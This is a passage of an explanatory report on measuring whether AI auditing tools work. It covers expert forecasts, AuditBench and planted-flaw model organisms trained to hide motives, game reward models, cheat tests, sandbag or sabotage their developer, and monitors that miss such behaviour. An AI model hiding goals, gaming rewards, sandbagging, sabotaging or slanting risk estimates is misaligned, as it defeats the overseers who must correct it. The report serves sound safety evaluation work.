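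The best evidence for performance weights comes from Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke, who analysed 33 studies in 2017. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the researchers scored the panel on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the panel on the rest, performance weights won in 26. That still favours the method, although Cooke invented it. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen made a similar check on fewer studies and found no clear advantage.

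### Five experts on malware

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA on a question about AI and cybercrime. They told experts that a criminal group attacking a large company had a 25% chance of creating and deploying its malware without an LLM. They then showed the experts five puzzles from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its LLM could solve.

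The workshop took two hours. The experts spent 15 minutes on each puzzle: seven and a half on reading and a first estimate, five on discussion, and two and a half on a second estimate. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven completed every estimate. Murray and colleagues then removed two who had misread the question. The experts thought that the LLMs of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that an LLM able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

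The experts worked in two groups, which settled on different arguments. One group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware is messier than the puzzles, so success at the puzzles is weak evidence of success with malware. By the third puzzle, the published estimates come from three people in one group and two in the other, with averages of 39% and 30%. If the researchers had run only one group, they would have missed the most important disagreement.

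The discussions changed people's answers. On the first puzzle, one expert went from 75% to 30%, apparently because the discussion corrected a misunderstanding. On the fourth, another expert went from 40% to 55%, while the other two members of the group finished at 60%. We can't tell from the numbers whether this expert learned something or gave in to the group. Some participants also felt tempted to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles kept getting harder.

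A more ambitious version followed in December, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Experts use IDEA to estimate the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. A computer then picks an expert at random, with equal probability, combines that expert's estimates, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible losses. The experts do some calibration exercises as training, but the results don't affect how likely each expert is to be picked.

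Breaking a risk into steps makes each estimate easier, but it also compounds errors. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the experts put each step at 60%, their estimate for the whole attack rises to about 8%. The process also takes each expert up to a month of part-time work for one kind of attack.

As a check, the researchers gave a cybersecurity specialist 12 baseline probabilities, including three they had deliberately falsified, and the specialist objected to all three. This suggests that this specialist would notice gross errors, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

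Nine experts took part in the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. Disagreement also grew with the imagined AI's capability, so the panel was least certain about the most capable systems, which would matter most.

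### What experts expect from safeguards

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI companies could take. The experts said whether they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, agreement was 70–91% for reporting and sharing information about safety incidents, 70–86% for risk assessments before release, and 62–87% for audits by outsiders before release.

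The survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. With an auditing tool, we mainly want to know whether people can carry out the audit well. The survey also measured how many experts expected a reduction, not how large a reduction they expected. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, where people would have to make the measures work.

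Two years later, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger Delphi study, with 272 experts in 37 countries. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. Because they rated only those risks, the number of judges for each of the 24 risks ranged from 34 to 163. The "catastrophic" level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

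They did this for a future in which organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks, and again for one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new protections | With pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers | 17% | 7% |

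The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new protections. Five risks stayed above 10% even with new protections, and none fell below 5%.

These figures are weak evidence that any particular safeguard works. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would be effective, and the description was a single sentence, so experts may have imagined quite different ones. The experts also knew that the second future included efforts to reduce risk, so nearly any reasonable person would have given it lower numbers. The largest falls were among the risks that started highest, perhaps only because those had further to fall.

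Even with 272 experts, a panel's reliability depends on who is on it. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts were specialists in AI risk without a proven record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about specific measures. The typical specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and the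 law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

The specialists therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This is a clear and useful statement of what they believe, but nobody has seen the measures do it, and ten years without such an epidemic would barely help us tell whether they worked. The chance of ten such years would be 88% if the true risk were 1.25% a year, and 96% if it were 0.4%.

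Evidence that a safeguard worked has to come from a comparison, such as how many forbidden requests get through with and without a filter. The comparison answers a narrower question than how likely an epidemic is, but researchers can get the result in days, and they could test their experts on questions like this.

### How experts have done so far

The main obstacle to using Cooke's model on AI risk is that catastrophes are rare. But experts have made many smaller forecasts about AI, and the outcomes of some are now known.

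In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

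Across all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so a panel can gain a good deal from combining its members' forecasts with equal weight.

The tournament also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Performance weighting relies on the assumption that skill on seed questions carries over to the questions that matter. The accurate forecasters held a wide range of views on AI catastrophe, so weighting by accuracy would probably have changed the estimate little. Nobody can yet check whether it would have made the estimate more accurate.

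More recent forecasts of test scores were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers and recruited through social media and a newsletter. Around the start of 2025, they predicted what AI would achieve by the end of the year.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
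| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. Similarly, most of the specialists who had judged the biological safeguards expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. This is a reason to be less confident in their forecasts about safeguards, though it doesn't refute them.

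Experts do not always underestimate AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomized trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some novices could use only the internet, and others could also use LLMs.

| Who forecast | Success with the internet only | Success with LLMs too |
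|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This trial is the closest match to a study of a safety tool, because the forecasters had to predict how much software would improve people's work. Most expected a large benefit, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were so few virologists that the gap between them and the other forecasters could be due to chance.

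These results suggest that the direction of the forecasters' errors depended on the question. They often underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, but in the one trial of people using AI, they overestimated how much it would help. An expert who has just seen an auditing tool do well in a demonstration could also overestimate how much it will help auditors.

Most newer forecasts can't be checked yet. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from May and June 2026 from the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

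On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't settle the second question, because the models were already out and the question was about a restriction on their initial release. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the government's action almost exactly and not yet have been counted as correct.

The institute hopes to learn what its most accurate forecasters believe about other topics, which may eventually provide a basis for weighting them. A team with a safety tool could get such a basis sooner. Before each small test of Lantern, the bank could ask its auditors to predict how many of the next 50 flagged conversations an outside checker will confirm as harmful. After a few months, it would have a set of seed questions about the tool itself.

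### Language models as substitute experts

Because experts are scarce and expensive, some researchers have tried replacing them with LLMs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists discussed the idea. The specialists thought that people who understand both AI and the field at risk give the most valid estimates but are very rare. Superforecasters are an alternative, though nobody knows how well they would answer very technical questions. LLMs would be much cheaper than either.

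According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI forecasters are probably now about as accurate as superforecasters on a broad set of questions. But the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Jackson and colleagues add that comparisons between AI and human forecasters haven't yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

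In the December 2025 risk-modelling method, one LLM plays five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and the researchers average the answers. When they gave it two sets of hacking tasks that measure similar abilities, its estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The estimates were therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong. The LLM's estimates were also close to those of one of the two groups in the malware workshop. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the groups disagreed with each other and most sensible estimates would have been close to one of them.

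Five characters played by one model are also not five independent experts. If their answers have a correlation of 0.9, the five together carry little more information than a single answer, by the formula for effective sample size. In the companion study, the LLMs gave probabilities close to those of human experts but predicted a smaller total risk, and they were less uncertain than the humans, especially about highly capable AI. A company that replaced its panel with LLMs might therefore get lower risk estimates with narrower ranges, without any evidence that the estimates or the ranges were more accurate.

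Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, because the system estimating the danger would be similar in kind to the one that might be dangerous. A more capable model might infer that people will use its answers to decide what AI is allowed to do, and slant them accordingly. Policymakers may also be reluctant to rely on a model's estimates, even if it forecasts as well as a person.

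Jackson and colleagues recommend putting LLMs through a structured process like those used with human experts, keeping people in charge, and comparing estimates with experimental results. The laboratory trial with novices would make a good test, since 77 people have already tried to predict its results. But the model would need to have been trained before those results came out and have no internet access. Otherwise it might reproduce results from its training data or look them up.

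## Can a tool be tested on models with flaws planted in them?

Yes, one team can train a known flaw into a model, then count how often investigators find it with and without a tool. This test doesn't rely on the investigators' opinions of whether the tool helped. On one set of 56 flawed models, the best tool raised an AI investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58%, while the worst lowered it to 22%. But these scores depend heavily on how the team planted the flaw, and it isn't clear how well they predict success with flaws that nobody planted.

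### From an opinion to a success rate

In a planted-flaw test, one team trains a flaw into a model. Investigators who don't know what the flaw is examine the model and report what they find, and a grader compares their report with the planted flaw. Researchers call the altered model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

The marginal value of a tool is:

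success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Suppose the bank in the Lantern example trains a copy of its chatbot to push expensive loans on customers who mention debt. If 6 of 20 auditors find the fault by reading conversations, and 9 of another 20 find it with Lantern, the marginal value of Lantern is 45% − 30%, or 15 percentage points. That figure applies only to those auditors, that fault and that time limit. It would probably be smaller if the auditors already had another good tool. The marginal value can also be negative, because using Lantern leaves auditors less time for other methods.

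### Four teams and one hidden motive

In 2025, Anthropic had four human teams investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The motive involved reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training in imitation of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, and the target had learned to exploit them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the researchers planted this motive in two stages:

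1. They trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The other five preferences tested whether the model had learned to please reward models in general or had merely picked up 47 habits, which would give it no reason to show the other five. The invented research also claimed that reward models penalize answers that admit to flaws in training, which gave the model a reason for secrecy.

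*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the motive. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of their techniques was the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into "features", which researchers can label with a concept such as "chocolate in recipes". But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this model depended crucially on access to its training data.

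The game showed that people can uncover a hidden motive in a model, which was not obvious beforehand. It couldn't show how much any one tool contributed. Even if the team that failed had been the only one without a particular tool, that would happen by chance one time in four. If the same team had also lacked the training data, researchers couldn't tell which of the two it had needed. The teams' skill would have mattered too. To isolate a tool's effect, researchers would need to recruit many teams, assign the tool to some of them at random, and give them all the same access to everything else.

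A team also can't play the same game twice, because it knows the answer after the first round. This is one reason researchers began to replace the human teams with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that solved the game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

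### AuditBench

AuditBench applies the same design to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and planted each one in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others depend on the context. One is subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that displayed it, and the other half from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had displayed it. At first the models were too easy to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that the conversation-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained ones on about 51%. The researchers therefore used two methods to train all of the models to stop confessing. The more effective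 one, KTO, showed the model both confessions to avoid and good answers to copy.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another LLM checked whether any of them matched. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool.

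| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Marginal value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | – |
| Text completion, in bulk | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| User sampling, in bulk | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Prefilling, in bulk | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Petri's results | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% | −13.2 |

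The three best tools take the target out of its usual role. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer and the target continues from there. The bulk versions use a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once.

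The model that flatters Anthropic's staff behaves normally with everyone else, so plain chat rarely revealed the flattery. With user sampling, the model had to write user messages itself, and it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

The averages hide large differences between models. Bulk text completion succeeded about 85% of the time on document-trained models, which implies a rate of about 31% on conversation-trained ones. On the hardest group, models that were trained on conversations and then with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

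Five of the tools read or alter the target's activations. On average, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four points on models trained with KTO.

The scoring is generous. An agent wins even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, though a company's auditors would have to follow up all ten. Because every model has a planted flaw, the score also doesn't penalize false alarms about sound models. The scoring can also be too harsh, because the agent gets no credit for finding a real fault that the original model already had.

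### Good evidence, wrong answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a judge decide whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

The agent often left a good tool unused or used it badly. It never tried one-at-a-time text completion in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often supplied an opening the target would probably have chosen anyway. This explains much of the advantage of the bulk versions, which generate varied prompts themselves.

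Noisy tools distracted the agent from more useful work. Honesty steering adjusts the target's activations to encourage honesty, but the adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated these false confessions. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat. On a model that gives in to users who are wrong, they found the behaviour in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for agents with plain chat. But they did worse on a model that withholds information to protect animals, succeeding 37 times compared with 60.

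Sometimes the agent saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Another target grew more and more excited as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

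A demonstration in which a tool shows the right clue is weak evidence that investigators will solve more cases with it, because the person giving the demonstration already knows which clue matters.

### Would human auditors make the same mistakes?

All three failures have human parallels. The clinicians in OpenAI's workshops could have tried their rules on a public chatbot, but nobody saw them do it. The developers in METR's first trial kept using AI that slowed them down. Data scientists have confidently misread interpretability charts.

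The size of the gap may be quite different for people. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a specialist who has used a sparse autoencoder for a year knows which of its features are usually noise. People also learn from one audit to the next, while the agent started afresh each time. But people get tired, and a bulk tool that returns 100 transcripts gives them a lot to read. AuditBench is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong with a tool than of how often it will go wrong for experts.

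Researchers still run auditing games with human players. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests. The institute found no "silver bullet" for detecting sandbagging, and tools that read activations were useful but fragile. Anthropic has also run a blind game to check its own audits, using three models it had trained to sabotage the company.

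To measure how much a tool adds for human auditors, researchers would need to assign it at random over many audits. Suppose human auditors succeed as often as the agent did, 35.5% of the time with plain chat and 58% with the best tool. A study would need about 76 audits in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twelve experts would each do about 13 audits. If an audit takes eight hours and experts earn the $100 an hour that the PolicyPad study paid, their fees would total about $122,000. To detect a gain of ten percentage points, the study would need about 750 audits in total.

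AI agents are so much cheaper than people that it makes sense to have them try tools first. But a tool that doesn't help an agent might still help a person, so a company that screened its tools this way could discard some good ones.

### Reading a motive from activations

Later in 2026, researchers used the hidden-motive model to test natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into plain text. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that an agent could solve the game with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about the invented Oxford paper, but not with one trained without them. This raised a doubt about interpretability tools, because the autoencoder might have been little more than a complicated way of searching the training data.

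Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this shortcut by training both kinds of autoencoder on general text. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the target with different sets of tools. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, and the text for that moment included the phrase "known reward model biases".

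A gain of at least nine points is impressive for such a hard task, though the agent still failed more than five times out of six. Natural language autoencoders added nothing when the agent could search the documents from the target's first stage of training, because it often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost at once. They also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. They mainly helped the agent connect a behaviour it had already noticed with the motive behind it. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition.

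### Flaws that nobody planted

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. When researchers train a model intensively on one odd subject, that subject can show up in its activations even when the conversation is about something else. An investigator then only has to look for whatever seems out of place, but a natural flaw may not leave such a trace.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with flaws that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a short program and, in 26 of 30 attempts, gave the wrong range for the random numbers the program would produce. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently misled it. An AI agent found thousands of such cases for about $1 to $2 each.

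Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the target's behaviour. It always saw the original conversation, and sometimes could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions, although all of them had helped in earlier tests with planted flaws. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

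The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the resulting behaviour but almost never connected them. Outputs from natural language autoencoders explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

This is a serious warning, but the origin of the flaw was not the only difference between the test and an audit. The predictor only had to judge a cause that someone else had proposed, whereas an auditor also has to think of one. A tool could be good at suggesting causes even if it is poor at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this defence works for natural language autoencoders. They looked at four published cases in which the tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. However, it is easier to choose a good description once the cause is known.

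They also acknowledge that their test covers only faults whose causes can be found by editing the prompt. In practice, anyone could find those causes by making the edit. Interpretability tools matter most when no such check exists, for example when a model may suspect it is being tested but doesn't mention it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool's failure on cases that can be checked is a bad sign for how it would do on those that can't.

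### The same flaw, planted differently

Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' scores still varied widely between methods. Which method made a quirk easiest to detect depended on the quirk, the tool and the underlying model.

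They then trained new models on the flawed models' answers, which passed on the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the new ones. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that training on unnatural text had left obvious traces in the original models that the new ones didn't inherit.

The hidden-motive model shows the same sensitivity. In the original model, user sampling exposed the motive in 1.2% of samples, and asking the model to continue a description of "the assistant" exposed it in 11.4%. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model with a different base model and a simpler training method, and both rates fell almost to zero.

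Planting a flaw can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 small models trained to follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models. Their chat scores were 86% of the original model's, and a judge could easily tell their reasoning from the original's. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models by a gentler method, those that regained the most general ability also tended to show the largest improvement in the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's likely output words partway through its computation. This is a correlation, but it suggests that some tools have failed tests because the model was damaged.

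AuditBench had a similar problem. Some of its models would finish an answer and then write the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the KTO training data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

Wang and colleagues propose blending the flawed model with the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

The weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and q lies between 0 and 1. Lowering q reduces the damage to the model but also weakens the flaw, so researchers can look for a value that repairs most of the damage and keeps the flaw. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on flaws planted by several methods and matched for strength, including the second-hand kind. Neither remedy makes a planted flaw natural, but a tool that succeeds on all of these models is less likely to be relying on a quirk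 of one training method.

### Tuning a tool to the test

If researchers develop and test a tool on the same flaws, it may work well only on those flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues used six of the 14 behaviours to choose their tools' settings, and the overall success rates include those six. They published the results for every model, so others can calculate the rates for the remaining eight.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read their target model's activations at the depth where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they read from a later point in the model, the text didn't mention reward models at all. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know where to look, and might need several autoencoders. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules undervalued it. They settled the new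 rules before grading all the attempts, but the change could only help tools that read activations.

Publishing a planted flaw creates a further problem, because an AI investigator's training data may then include descriptions of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 partly because it lacked information about the original game. Capable investigators without that information will become harder to find. To test Lantern fairly, the bank could pay an outside firm to plant a new fault in the chatbot for each test, and tell Lantern's developers what it was only after the auditors had reported.

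## What can be learned from tools in use at AI labs?

In a field deployment, people use a tool in their ordinary work for weeks or months while someone records its effects. This can show whether the tool still helps once people are used to it. But when a whole lab uses a tool, nobody sees what would have happened without it, and few published accounts from AI labs provide that comparison. The most informative accounts report tests of a lab's checks on cases with a known answer, such as models trained to misbehave or incidents that have already happened.

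### What ordinary use adds

Suppose the bank in the Lantern example gives the tool to all its auditors for six months. They use it on real conversations, with deadlines and interruptions, and meet problems that researchers would not have thought to put in a study. By the third month, any extra care they took because the display was new has probably faded. The logs also record who still uses Lantern. If 11 of 12 auditors praised it in January and only three use it in June, the logs are better evidence of what they think of it than their earlier praise.

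Continued use doesn't prove that a tool works. Most developers in METR's first trial kept using an AI tool that had slowed them down. Low use can also be a misleading measure of a tool's value, since a tool that people open twice a year might find the two worst faults.

After an auditor reports a fault, the bank can also record whether engineers fixed it and whether customers stopped getting the bad replies. A laboratory session ends before any of this happens.

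The bank still needs a comparison. If auditors found 15 faults a month before Lantern and 20 a month with it, Lantern may have helped them find more, or a new version of the chatbot may have had more faults to find. If everyone started using Lantern on the same day, the bank can't tell these explanations apart.

### Four ways to get a comparison

The bank could introduce Lantern to its audit teams a few at a time. Until the last team starts, some teams have Lantern and others don't, and all of them face the same chatbot and customers. This staggered design needs a random order, because managers tend to give a new tool to the keenest team first. It also needs a way to confirm faults without relying on Lantern, and enough teams. If two of four teams start first and both do better than the other two, chance alone would produce that result one time in six. If four of eight teams start first and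 all do better than the rest, chance alone would produce that result one time in 70.

The bank could also let Lantern check every conversation but hide its flags in a random tenth of them. The bank has far more conversations than teams, so this gives it more data. Someone must later establish which conversations contained faults, and auditors must not be able to look up the hidden flags. But hiding flags measures the effect of taking Lantern away from people who are used to it. If they now read less carefully than they did before they had Lantern, the measured effect will be larger than what Lantern added to their old way of working.

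Companies have already randomized access to other software. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) analysed trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a random subset of developers an AI coding assistant. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks. Even with 4,867 developers, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 6% to 46%, so a company with a few dozen auditors is unlikely to get a precise estimate.

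A company that has already given the tool to one department can make a before-and-after comparison with a control group. Suppose auditors in the loans department found 12 faults a month before Lantern and 20 after. Over the same period, auditors in the savings department, who never had it, went from 10 to 15. The loans department gained eight and the savings department gained five, so the estimate for Lantern is three extra faults a month. The bank needs records from before the change and a good reason to think the two departments would have changed by the same amount without Lantern. It should at least check that their counts moved together in earlier months.

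The bank could also run Lantern on records of past incidents to see what it would have flagged. This test needs complete records of incidents that Lantern's developers didn't use when they built it. It also needs plenty of ordinary conversations, because a tool that flags everything would catch every incident. The test can't show whether an auditor would have acted on a flag, and it leaves out any incident that nobody noticed.

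### Ten faults that only Lantern's users found

A counterfactual audit examines a tool in use to learn what people would have found or decided without it. The phrase is descriptive and not an established term. Suppose the bank, before releasing a new chatbot, randomly divides its reviewers into two groups. Both groups get the same conversations and the same number of hours, but only one has Lantern.

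| | Found without Lantern | Missed without Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| **Found with Lantern** | 10 | 10 |
| **Missed with Lantern** | 5 | Unknown |

The group with Lantern found 20 faults and the group without it found 15. Ten were common to both, so the bank now knows of 25. To estimate how many faults both groups missed, it can use capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. The reviewers without Lantern found 10 of the 20 faults on the other group's list, which is half. If they also found half of all the faults, their 15 implies a total of 30:

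estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

By this estimate, five faults remain. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the total number of faults could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

Lantern doesn't deserve credit for all ten faults that only its group found, because two groups working without it would also have found different faults. If a second group without Lantern found a random half of the 30 faults, seven or eight of its 15 would be ones the first had missed. The bank could check this by adding such a group to the audit.

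The estimate of 30 assumes that the faults one group finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 18 easy faults, which the group with Lantern finds 90% of the time and the group without it finds 60% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each group finds 10% of the time. On average, the groups would find about 20 and 15 faults, with about ten in common. The estimate would still be about 30, but the true total would be 58. Both groups would look more thorough than they are because the faults they have in common are almost all easy ones.

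Other errors raise the estimate. If the two groups describe the same fault differently and the bank counts it as two faults, the overlap shrinks. With an overlap of eight instead of ten, the estimate would be about 38.

Automated monitors raise the same difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute built a monitor to detect models cheating in its tests, then estimated how often the monitor missed cheating by running it on examples that people had found by hand. Those examples leave out any cheating that people overlooked, so the true miss rate could be higher. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

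The bank should also ask both groups what they would have recommended. If both would have recommended delaying the release, the extra faults found with Lantern gave the engineers more to fix but didn't change the decision.

### Anthropic's test of its own audits

Anthropic audits each new Claude model before release, partly to find out whether it would sabotage the company's work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an audit would notice a saboteur. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison.

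Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, using the same settings as in a real audit. Sam Bowman, who does similar work in the company's real audits, then had two hours to judge blind which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

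The automated part of the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when the software combined thousands of them into an overall report and average scores. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The test therefore shows what Anthropic would have missed without a human reader, but it doesn't show what Petri adds, because Treutlein and colleagues didn't have anyone audit the models without it.

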